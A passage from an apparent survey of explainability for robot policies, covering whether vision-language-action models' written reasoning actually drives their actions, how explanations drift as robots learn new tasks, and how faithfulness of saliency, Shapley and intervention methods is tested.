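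Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful. In 200 driving scenes, they compared a model's reasoning text before and after reinforcement learning. The planned path often came closer to the expert's even when the text stayed the same or got worse. This would be expected if training rewards the path and leaves the text largely unsupervised.

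The most direct test is to edit the text and see whether the robot follows. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that all take place in one scene, so the camera image alone doesn't reveal the goal. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, for example turning "stove" into "cream cheese box". Success always means completing the original task, and each row covers 600 attempts:

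| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects inserted | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

Even with the instruction still wrong, correct reasoning raised success from 11.5 to 59.3 per cent, and it helped in all ten tasks. The reasoning text therefore affects the action, but it is far from the only influence. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below. When the instruction was correct and the reasoning was wrong, the robot still did what the user had asked in about three quarters of attempts. In an earlier run on three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, wrong names in the reasoning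 lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected mistakes in the reasoning instead of inserting them. While a model is writing, their software estimates whether the text will be correct and steers the choice of words if it probably won't be. For the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, the share of texts that another AI model judged correct rose from 76 to 90 per cent, and the collision rate in the harder simulated drives fell by 30 per cent. In one scene, the original text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight on, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. With the corrected text, the car slowed to a stop.

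The share of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the gripper was holding something that were correct rose from 69 to 90 per cent, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed. This fits the findings of Trinh and colleagues better than it first appears, because the name of the target object gives the action stage information that the image may not contain, whereas the cameras usually show whether the gripper is holding the object. The same model's text can therefore be a fairly good guide to which object the robot will reach for but a poor guide to why it closes its gripper.

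How much the reasoning text matters also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the instruction and the reasoning described different tasks. The model carried out the task in the reasoning in 94 per cent of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests the reasoning without giving the model wrong text. It cuts the reasoning off after each step, forces the model to act, and measures how far the action is from the one the model would have chosen after the full text. A large difference means the later steps mattered. With no reasoning, the difference was notably small, so much of the action was apparently settled before the first step.

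Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between a driving model's text and its actions through training. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks whether the scene description fits the image, whether each step fits the one before, and whether the path fits the stated reasons. The driving model is rewarded based on these checks. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over training that checks only whether text and action agree. On artificially altered scenes, the model responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. They prove that a faithful model would always pass such checks, provided the checker makes no mistakes, but a model could also pass without using the text to choose its action.

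### Language models as narrators

A separate language model can also describe a robot's behaviour from its logs. The description is generated after the action and doesn't affect it, so editing the text can't test whether it is faithful. A log of sensor readings and movements can show that the robot turned left 40 centimetres from a chair, but "because of the chair" is a guess unless the log also contains results from an intervention test, such as the robot's choice with the chair removed from the simulated scene.

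A language model can still write a bad report from good evidence. ChatGPT, for example, did not point out the arithmetic errors in Lu and colleagues' prompt. A safer design would use ordinary software to select the facts and do the arithmetic, use the language model only for the wording, and let the user open the log entry behind each statement.

### What an ordinary user could see

A list of active features would mean little to someone at home. General features could drive a simple display such as "about to grasp" or "carrying", but a gripper sensor and the arm's position already provide most of that information without the risk of a wrong label. Features are more useful to the manufacturer. For example, they could hint that a robot has memorised its training scenes and needs testing in rearranged rooms.

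The most useful part of a robot's written reasoning to show users is which object it intends to handle, displayed before it moves. If the user has asked for the stove and the screen shows the cream cheese box, the user has time to press stop. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rewriting a model's reasoning from human feedback raised success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Users might therefore be able to correct the plan as well as read it. The manufacturer would have to control who can edit the text, because an intruder could also redirect the robot by changing it.

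The display should present the text as a plan that the robot may not follow, not as the reason for its action. A statement such as "the cup is in the gripper" may have no effect on the arm, even when the statement is wrong, so the picture from the wrist camera would serve the user better.

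## What happens to explanations when the robot learns a new task

An explanation describes one version of a robot's network. Once further training has changed the weights, the manufacturer can explain the same input again and compare the two results. *Explanation drift* is the distance between them:

$$D(x) = d\big(E(\pi_{old},x),\;E(\pi_{new},x)\big)$$

Here x is the input, such as a stored lidar scan, π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the new learning, E is the explanation method, and d is a distance measure. A common choice for d is the sum of the absolute differences between two maps.

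The result depends on E, as the imaginary robot with three distance readings shows. Its policy set the speed to half the smaller of the front and right readings. Suppose the robot then trains in a corridor with a wall always on its right, and its new policy sets the speed to half the front reading, ignoring the right one. With 1 metre free in front and 1.2 metres on the right, both policies set the speed to 0.5 metres per second.

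| Method | Old policy (left, front, right) | New policy (left, front, right) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0, −0.55, −0.45 | 0, −1.00, 0 | 0.90 |
| Change in speed if the reading becomes 3 m | 0, +0.10, 0 | 0, +1.00, 0 | 0.90 |

A manufacturer that checked only the gradients would report no drift. But if someone clears the way ahead, the old policy passes the object on the right at 0.6 metres per second, and the new policy passes it at 1.5 metres per second.

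Drift can also appear when nothing important has changed. Methods that rely on random sampling give a slightly different map each time. As with refitted decision trees, explaining the unchanged policy several times first shows how much the maps vary by chance, and only larger differences should count as drift. If a new task doubles every reward, the values in a map of the Q-values also double, even though the robot still prefers the same actions. The percentages converted from Q-values had the same problem with scale.

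### The same action for new reasons

Suppose the navigation robot learned to turn left at a chair in the living room and has since trained in the kitchen. Its action at the chair may or may not have changed, and so may its reasons:

| | Same reasons | New reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | It still turns left because the chair is in the way | It still turns left, but now because there is a wall on the right |
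| Changed action | It still turns because of the chair, but half a metre earlier | It turns back at the door, because the doorway is as narrow as the gaps where it collided in the kitchen |

An owner will notice if the robot turns earlier or refuses to go through the door, and can ask why. If it still turns left at the chair, the owner has no reason to ask, even though last month's explanation may now be false. The error becomes apparent only when someone moves the chair away from the wall, into the middle of the room, and the robot drives into it.

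Neuroscientists study a similar change in brains, called representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance. A robot's representation can change without changing its reasons for acting. For example, if two units in a layer swapped places along with all their connections, the robot would respond to every scene exactly as before. A saliency map would stay the same, but a display that labelled the first unit "carrying" would now be wrong.

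*Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an image filter that detects eyes may respond to whole faces after further training. Anyone comparing the inside of two networks has to allow for such changes, so the researchers matched filters by what they highlighted rather than by their position in the network. Their network, which wrote captions for photographs, learned 19 kinds of object and then five more, one at a time. The old and new highlighting overlapped well in the first of the network's five blocks of layers. The overlap fell most sharply at the third block, from 0.64 to 0.39 for a picture of a bird.

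The new networks' maps matched the outlines of the objects about as well as the old networks' maps did, even though the networks performed differently. Someone who checked only whether the maps looked sensible would have missed the change in performance. But the researchers had picked the best match from thousands of maps, so they were likely to find a good one anyway.

### Measurements on classifiers

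Nearly all measurements of explanation drift come from classifiers, which sort images or sounds into categories. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, suspected that networks forget partly because they lose the evidence behind their earlier decisions. Their method extends replay. With each stored image, it also keeps the saliency map that the network produced when it had just learned the task. Later training adds a penalty for departing from that map:

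$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert E_\theta(x) - \hat{s} \rVert_1\right]$$

Here x is a stored image, ŝ is its stored map and E_θ(x) is the current network's map for that image. The penalty is the average explanation drift over the stored images. The preferred maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method applied to the network's last image-filtering layer. Each map has 7 by 7 values and takes up 196 bytes, while the uncompressed image takes up about 150,000.

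The networks learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 10 or 20 groups and could store up to 2,000 images. Adding the penalty to existing replay methods raised accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent on average, and also helped two methods that store no images. With the penalty, the networks relied mainly on the object in pictures they classified correctly and on the background in those they got wrong.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for the theory about lost reasons than it may seem, because any penalty that limits changes in how a network processes old images can reduce forgetting, whether or not the maps capture the reasons for its decisions.

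Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023), in *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, set out to measure drift rather than prevent it. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for approximating Shapley values. Their networks learned ten categories of handwritten digits or photographs, two at a time. The researchers then computed SHAP values for test images from the first two categories and compared them with those of a network that had learned all ten categories together. To compare where the values lay in the image, they averaged them over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and took the mean squared difference. The table gives this difference in ten-thousandths:

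| Images | No protection | Replay, selected examples | Replay, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first category | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Digits, second category | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Photographs, first category | 11 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Photographs, second category | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Replay reduced the drift by 40 to 52 per cent for the digits and by more than half for the photographs, but increased it for spoken words. The researchers classified the words with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs. Replay raised its accuracy from about 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, but left its SHAP values much further from those of the jointly trained network. When the researchers fixed the recurrent part at random values and trained only the rest, accuracy was similar and the explanations stayed stable. Explanations of a network without recurrence were also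 stable, so the trained recurrent part appears to be the cause.

This matters for robots because many policies use earlier inputs. But Cossu and colleagues never compared a network with its own earlier version. Two accurate networks can solve the same problem in different ways, so a large distance from the jointly trained network doesn't prove that the explanation changed during learning. For the spoken words, their measure compared only the totals of positive SHAP values, so it would miss a shift from one part of the recording to another if the total stayed the same. It would also register a change in overall strength even if the pattern stayed the same.

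*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) adds that the method used to protect old tasks from being forgotten affects how a network's internal representation changes. With replay, networks retained their performance on old tasks while the representation gradually shifted. Strong penalties on weight changes nearly froze the representation but also limited later learning. The comparison is only qualitative because the methods were not matched for how much they retained or learned.

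### When the stored map is already wrong

Penalizing drift makes sense only if the old reasons were good. A robot might turn left because the free path in its training rooms was always on the left. If later training teaches it to respond to the chair instead, its explanation drifts because its reasons have improved, and Ebrahimi's penalty would discourage this improvement.

In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) describe how this can get worse over a series of tasks, in what they call a self-referential drift loop. If a network has begun to recognise guitars by the stage behind them, the stored map highlights the stage. Training then rewards the network for continuing to rely on the stage, so the error carries over into each later task.

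Their remedy is to take the target from outside the network. A language model lists visual features of each category, such as "curved beak" for a kind of bird. A separate program, SAM 3, marks those features in the stored images. Training then minimises three terms:

$$L_{total} = L_{task} + \lambda_{concept}L_{concept} + \lambda_{stab}L_{stab}$$

L_task penalises wrong classifications. L_concept penalises low relevance in the marked regions, measured with maps that trace the output back through the layers. L_stab penalises changes in the pattern of relevance across the background. The two λ factors weight the last two terms.

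The formula is meant to reduce relevance in the background only indirectly. Elisha and colleagues rely on the fact that the relevance of all pixels adds up to roughly the output score. If the score is 10 and the marked features account for 60 per cent of it, the background has 4. Raising the features' share to 80 per cent leaves the background with 2. But if the score also doubles to 20, the background's 20 per cent share is still 4. The researchers present the reduction as a hypothesis they tested, not a guarantee.

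The background term still uses a stored map from the network itself. The term compares only the pattern, so the background's relevance can shrink, but a misleading pattern can remain in a weaker form.

Elisha and colleagues report that their method had better accuracy, less forgetting and better explanations than about twenty others on five sets of images. It still did better when human annotations replaced the two outside models, so those models don't account for the whole gain. The better results on unusual images are more convincing than the better maps, because a network that relied on familiar backgrounds should do badly on them. The maps are poor evidence by themselves, since a network trained on maps might learn to produce the right ones without changing what its decisions depend on.

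The method would be harder to apply to a robot, because a beak is always relevant to recognising a bird, but a chair is relevant to a navigation robot only when it is in the way. Somebody would have to specify what should matter at each stage of each task. *XAI-Guided Continual Learning* (2025), a review of this area, notes that few continual-learning methods use explanations.

### What reinforcement-learning agents respond to during training

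Nobody seems to have published measurements of how explanations change as a robot learns a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning. The closest evidence on the reasons for an agent's actions comes from agents that each learn a single task.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracks saliency throughout training. The researchers computed a saliency map for each input in a fixed set and added up the relevance that fell on each object, such as the ball or the bricks in Breakout. Because the inputs stayed the same, any change in these totals had to come from changes in the network's weights.

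In one study, researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon responded less to the bricks and the displayed score and more to the ball and paddle, even before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and about 20 per cent in those trained with A2C and PPO.

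QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so the difference did not show in their scores. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The saliency totals had therefore correctly indicated which agents depended on the look of the bricks.

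In another experiment, agents trained to park a remote-controlled car by moving a joystick with a simulated 26-muscle arm. Early on, most of the reward came from reaching for the joystick, and the agents relied increasingly on information about the arm's position. As more reward came from parking, they relied more on vision. Even within this single task, an explanation from early in training would have been out of date by the end.

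In another task, the arm had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons put more relevance on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones, which could memorize the positions. The agents with moving buttons also scored much lower, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so relying more on the buttons didn't mean performing better.

*Learning New Tasks via Reusable Skills* (2026) measures how a robot's internal features change as it learns tasks in sequence. It compares the policy just after learning each task with the policy at the end of the sequence, using identical recorded inputs. With plain fine-tuning, the features that represent images and instructions drifted 1.4 times as far as with the paper's method, which builds new tasks from reusable skills. The features used to produce the next action drifted 5.7 times as far, and those for the whole planned sequence of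 actions drifted 6.9 times as far. The difference between the methods was much larger in the features closer to the action, but these distances don't show whether the robots had begun to respond to different objects.

Qin and Zhao's lidar robot could be used to fill this gap. With FECHRL, it kept most of its skill in earlier environments, so the hidden case, in which the command stays nearly the same but the reasons for it change, could well occur there. An engineer could store a thousand scans from the second environment and compute Shapley values for them with the policies saved after the second, third and fourth. Scans for which two policies give nearly the same command but have very different explanations would be candidates for the hidden case. Intervention tests on those two policies would then show whether the reasons had really changed.

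### Showing the owner what has changed

An owner who asks what has changed since last week wants a short answer. Scenes in which the robot now acts differently are easier to understand than a list of drift scores. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed summaries of this kind for comparing two agents. Their software looks for states in which the agents would choose different actions and shows what each would do. In user studies, people were better at identifying the superior agent with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that summarises each agent separately. Separate summaries can easily leave out the differences, since both may show important moments that the agents handle in the same way.

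The same approach works for comparing a robot's old and new policies, if the manufacturer keeps the old one. The software should omit trivial disagreements between the two, such as a speed difference of 0.02 metres per second on open floor, and show those that lead to a different route or a collision.

Disagreement summaries can't reveal the hidden case, because the policies agree in it. The software would also have to alter the scenes. For the robot with three readings, both policies give 0.5 metres per second in the original scene. With the object in front removed, they give 0.6 and 1.5, so the software should show users that altered scene. For a household robot, the software could remove or move one object at a time in a simulated room and look for new disagreements.

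The owner can also see which data led to the update. *RECALL* (2026) proposes collecting new demonstrations for vision-language-action models from states in which the model is uncertain. A log could then show that Tuesday's update used twelve demonstrations with the lower drawer, recorded after the robot became uncertain there. This would explain why the update took place but not all of its effects, since training on drawers may also change how the robot handles cupboards. To find out what the demonstrations changed, the manufacturer would have to train a second copy of the model without them and compare the two.

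Some robots learn readable rules about their surroundings, and changes to these rules can also serve as a record. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes an agent in a simulated grid world that learns rules for what each action leads to. If the yellow key stops opening the door and the blue one starts to, the agent detects that the old rule has failed, then splits it or adds a new one. A user could read the changed rule, but the agent still chooses its actions with a neural network, which it retrains on experience simulated from the rules. The rule therefore explains what the agent has learned about the door, but not how the network uses it.

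The simplest record is a list of retest results for the old skills. The owner needs to know which skills the manufacturer tested after the update, how many attempts each one got, and how many succeeded. The list should also include the skills that nobody retested, so that the owner doesn't assume they passed.

### A robot that stops and asks

*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026), a press release of 23 November from the Technical University of Munich, describes a robot that stops when it is unsure what to do, built by a team led by Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig. A person then works through the movement with the robot, which stores what it learns in an *adapter*, a small add-on to its network. According to the press release, this reduces the training required by up to 20 per cent, and the robot doesn't forget earlier skills.

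Two papers by the group describe the two abilities and test them separately. Both concern robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, not through reward.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, cover the uncertainty. Their policies refine random numbers into a planned movement, as π0.5 does. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the same policy on the same data in different orders. In situations that the training data cover well, the copies should refine the numbers in similar ways. The uncertainty score measures how far they differ, in simplified form:

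$$u(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\lVert v_1(x_s,o) - v_2(x_s,o)\rVert^2$$

Here o is what the robot observes, x_s is the half-finished movement at stage s (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end), v_1 and v_2 are the changes the two copies would make next, and N is the number of steps. The fraction gives later disagreements more weight. The robot raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set using 10 to 20 successful attempts at each task.

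Across two simulated benchmarks and a physical arm, the alarm had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 72 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best existing method scored 64. The alarm stayed silent in 81 per cent of successful attempts, which implies that it caught about 63 per cent of failures and would let the robot carry on in the rest. On the physical arm, using four copies instead of two raised the balanced accuracy from 73 to 78 per cent, but increased the delay the alarm added to each decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

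The group also used the score to choose which demonstrations to collect. After 150 demonstrations on the physical arm, this method's average success was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match its results, if they did so at all. The researchers retrained the policy itself on a mix of old and new data, without adapters, so old explanations could drift.

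If the owner asks why the robot stopped, the score shows only that two copies of the policy disagree. It doesn't show whether the cause is an unfamiliar pan or a strange camera angle, or whether the robot doesn't know how to do something or doesn't know what the owner wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that an uncertain robot should not always stop. Its system chooses between asking the user a question and requesting further training. The owner would then hear either "Which cup do you mean?" or a request for a demonstration, both of which are more informative than a halt.

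### Frozen skills

Adapters are the subject of Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*. The original network stays frozen, and each new task can add small adapters to selected layers. Training changes only the new parts. In slightly simplified notation, a layer then computes

$$M(x) = M_{base}(x) + A_{j^*}(x), \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert x - D_j(x) \rVert$$

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and M_base is the original layer. Each D_j is a small network that has learned to compress and rebuild the numbers typical of task j. The robot uses the adapter linked to the D_j that rebuilds x with the smallest error. If the errors are 0.8 for the bowl task, 0.3 for the drawer and 0.9 for the stove, the robot uses the drawer's adapter.

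In ten long simulated tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points with CLARE, 22.7 with replay and 74.7 with plain fine-tuning. The team also taught a physical arm five tasks in turn and retested all the earlier ones after each stage, with ten attempts per task:

| Task | Replay, just learned | Replay, after all five | CLARE, just learned | CLARE, after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
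| Put a bowl on a plate | 100% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Stack bowls | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Put a pot on a stove | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Close a drawer | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Put a block in the drawer and close it | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

An owner could use this kind of retest, but ten attempts is a small sample. With CLARE, the success rate with the pot went from 20 to 50 and then to 30 per cent over three stages. Even if the true rate stayed at 30 per cent, results from ten attempts would typically vary by about 14 points, so the changes may be mostly chance.

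Frozen parts of the network can keep an old explanation valid. If the robot sees a scene it knew before the update, each layer selects the same adapter as it did then, and the random starting numbers are the same, then every number in the network is also the same. The planned movement and the gradients are therefore identical, so the explanation drift is exactly zero. With replay or weight protection, the shared weights change, so any old explanation might no longer be valid.

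The argument depends on the layers selecting the same adapters as before. Each new task adds another D_j, which might have the lowest error on an old scene. If the bowl's D_j has an error of 0.30 and a new one has an error of 0.29, the robot switches to an adapter trained for something else, even though the bowl's own adapter is unchanged. The retests suggest that this seldom ruins an old task, but they can't rule it out for a particular scene.

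Methods that alter the scene need even more care. Shapley values and intervention tests depend on what the robot would do if, say, the plate were missing. Without the plate, the scene may resemble a newer task and activate a newer adapter. The correct answer to "What if the plate weren't there?" would then have changed, even though the robot still moves as before in the original scene.

An explanation of such a robot should therefore include which adapter it chose and how close the second choice was. "The robot chose the drawer skill by a wide margin" is more informative than a saliency map that leaves out the choice. That sentence may still be too simple, because each layer selects its own adapter and one movement can combine adapters from several tasks. Tasks can also share an adapter. In one simulated series of ten tasks, a stricter threshold for adding adapters reduced the number of adapters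 from 60 to 16.

A small rebuilding error also means only that the numbers resemble ones seen before, so the skill may still not suit the request. To test whether the choice of adapter mattered, an engineer could make the robot use the runner-up in a simulator and see whether the arm moves differently.

Adapters make it unusually easy to compare a robot's current policy with an earlier one. To restore last month's policy, the manufacturer only has to switch off the adapters and rebuilding networks added since then. The software can then run both versions on the same scenes and check for differences, without storing a full copy of every old network.

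Freezing an adapter also preserves any mistakes in what it learned. If the arm learned to find the bowl by the pattern on the tablecloth, it will keep doing so, and its explanation for the bowl task will remain stable. Training on later tasks can't correct the mistake because it never changes the bowl's adapter. Someone has to discover the error, for example by changing the tablecloth, and then retrain that skill.

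## How faithfulness is tested

Changing the tablecloth would show whether the arm really finds the bowl by the pattern underneath it. Researchers have many such tests of faithfulness, and the results can conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg, who wanted to keep faithfulness separate from plausibility, also proposed rules for testing faithfulness. They said testers shouldn't ask people to rate explanations or compare an explanation with what the system ought to respond to. If a robot turns left because of a scratch on the floor, a faithful explanation mentions the scratch.

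If users make better decisions with an explanation, that doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a language program whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

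Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to search for a single counterexample that proves a method unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so the search will nearly always succeed. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs. For example, if a robot's saliency maps were reliable in open rooms but not in corridors, its manufacturer could show them only in open rooms.

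### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects such compromises for decisions like bail and parole. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users don't know when.

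Even a copy that predicts a model's outputs almost perfectly may use different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She would replace COMPAS with a model of three readable rules, which she reports is equally accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, repeats her proposed policy that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

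Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers that an explanation may contain falsehoods if they make no difference to the decision it explains. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is false but makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. By contrast, a Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, and so put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail this standard, so she defends post-hoc explanation in principle more than she defends current methods. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise calls for refining and systematically validating these methods rather than abandoning them.

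A mathematical result gives Rudin some support. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. They prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that Shapley values are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. These explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple enough.

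Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and the gradient for the front reading is 0.5 metres per second per metre. If there is no limit on how much the gradient can change, the robot's speed with half a metre more space in front could be anything. If the gradient can change by at most 0.2 for each extra metre, the speed must be between 0.725 and 0.775 metres per second. A manufacturer could therefore make a gradient map more useful by publishing this limit with it.

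Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns. Robots are a harder case. None of the decision trees copied from the ship-docking network steered as well as the network did. If engineers can't find a readable controller that works well enough, they need to know how far they can trust an imperfect explanation.

### Removing inputs

The most common tests remove inputs that an explanation marks as important, run the network again and measure the change in its output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures of this general kind. Two of them are

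$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here s is the network's score for the output it chose, R is the set of inputs the explanation names, x^{∖R} is the input without them, and x^R contains only them. A high comprehensiveness score means the network needed those inputs, and a low sufficiency score means they are enough on their own. Deletion and insertion curves repeat the procedure step by step, removing or restoring the most important inputs first.

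Another measure, infidelity, tests the numbers in a map as well as their order:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\delta_i - \Delta\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta = s(x) - s(x-\delta)$$

δ is a random change to the inputs, φ_i is the map's value for input i, and Δ is the actual drop in score. The sum is the drop that the map predicts, so lower infidelity is better.

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the measures test different claims. A list of important inputs could mean that the output depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

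### Two identical sensors

Suppose a robot has two identical forward-facing sensors. Each gives a danger reading from 0 (clear) to 1 (contact), and the robot's braking force equals the larger reading. Both sensors now read 0.8.

| Readings left in place | Braking force |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 |
| First only | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting either reading alone changes nothing, so by this test neither matters. Shapley values give each reading 0.4, because the rules that Beechey and colleagues list require interchangeable inputs to share the full change of 0.8 equally. An explanation that named only the first sensor would have perfect sufficiency, because that sensor alone is enough for full braking, but zero comprehensiveness.

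Both answers are defensible. Deletion fits the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. A technician who wants to know whether the robot would still brake with one broken sensor needs this answer. Shapley values also give credit to a reading that would have made a difference if the other had been missing. An owner who asks why the robot braked needs the Shapley answer, since replying that neither reading mattered would be absurd.

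Yet another answer scores best on infidelity. If the tester deletes the first reading, the second and both equally often, a share of about 0.27 for each reading gives the lowest average squared error, 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the Shapley values and 0.21 for zeros. If the tester only deletes both together, the Shapley values have zero error. The choice of deletions therefore implies a view of what counts as a cause, even if the tester hasn't thought about it.

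### States the robot has never met

During training, the two sensors gave equal readings whenever both worked, so a policy that used the average, or only the first sensor, would have braked in the same way. Setting one reading to 0 gives the network an input it has never received, and its response may come from quirks that don't affect normal driving. The same can happen when a tester blurs a camera image or blanks part of a lidar scan.

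*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore proposes removing the inputs from both the training and test data, then training a new network before measuring accuracy. In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers knew which inputs were informative and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those inputs last. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75 per cent of the inputs and started on the informative ones, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell much earlier, so the ranking looked better than it was.

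However, retraining tests a new network rather than the one that needed explaining. If engineers removed the first sensor and retrained the robot, it would brake just as well with the second, whichever one the old policy had used. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that the results of retraining can contradict theory. If the tester removes only the inputs that count in favour of an output, the new network can still use the information in those that count against it.

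Retraining is practical for a small policy. At five minutes per run, training the Go2's network five times at each of ten levels of removal would take about four hours. But the new policies might take different routes, where the old explanation would not apply. For a robot, it is usually better to move or remove an object in a simulator and recalculate the sensor readings, as Atrey and colleagues did with game screens. The policy then at least receives readings that a real scene could produce.

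### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed the test that Huber and colleagues ran on game-playing agents. The test replaces the weights in the whole network or in one layer with random ones, which should change the map. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new map. A related test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the well-known methods guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced maps that didn't depend on the weights or the training data.

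Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a pattern generated from a checksum of the weights would also change completely whenever the weights did, yet it would explain nothing. Failing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on images made for the study, which contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

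### Changing the named cause

Passing an intervention test, such as taking away the chair, shows that the action changed in that situation as the explanation implied. It doesn't prove that the explanation names the cause correctly, as steering experiments with large robot models showed. Failing the test doesn't always refute the explanation either, because a second cause may have been enough to produce the same action, as with the two sensors.

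A program can also search for the smallest change to a state that changes the agent's action, instead of testing one suggested change. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for agents in games with a limited number of distinct states. It also maps the connected region of states around the current one in which the agent would act the same way. The search runs the policy itself, so errors in a surrogate model can't affect the answer. The paper also tracks these regions through training as the agents' behaviour changes from erratic to stable, so the method might help compare a robot before and after an update.

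The search gets harder as the number of inputs grows. With 30 lidar distances and only three levels for each, 60 states differ from the current one in a single reading, 1,740 in two and 32,480 in three. The search is manageable only if changing a few readings is enough to alter the action.

### Predicting new choices

In another test, people use the explanation to predict what the policy will do in states they haven't seen. A surrogate model can make these predictions itself, and this version of the test measures its fidelity. Accurate predictions show that the explanation contains usable information about the robot's behaviour. Concluding that it also gives the right reasons requires assuming that two models that always make the same choices reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as a hidden assumption behind many tests, and Rudin's COMPAS example is an argument against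 it.

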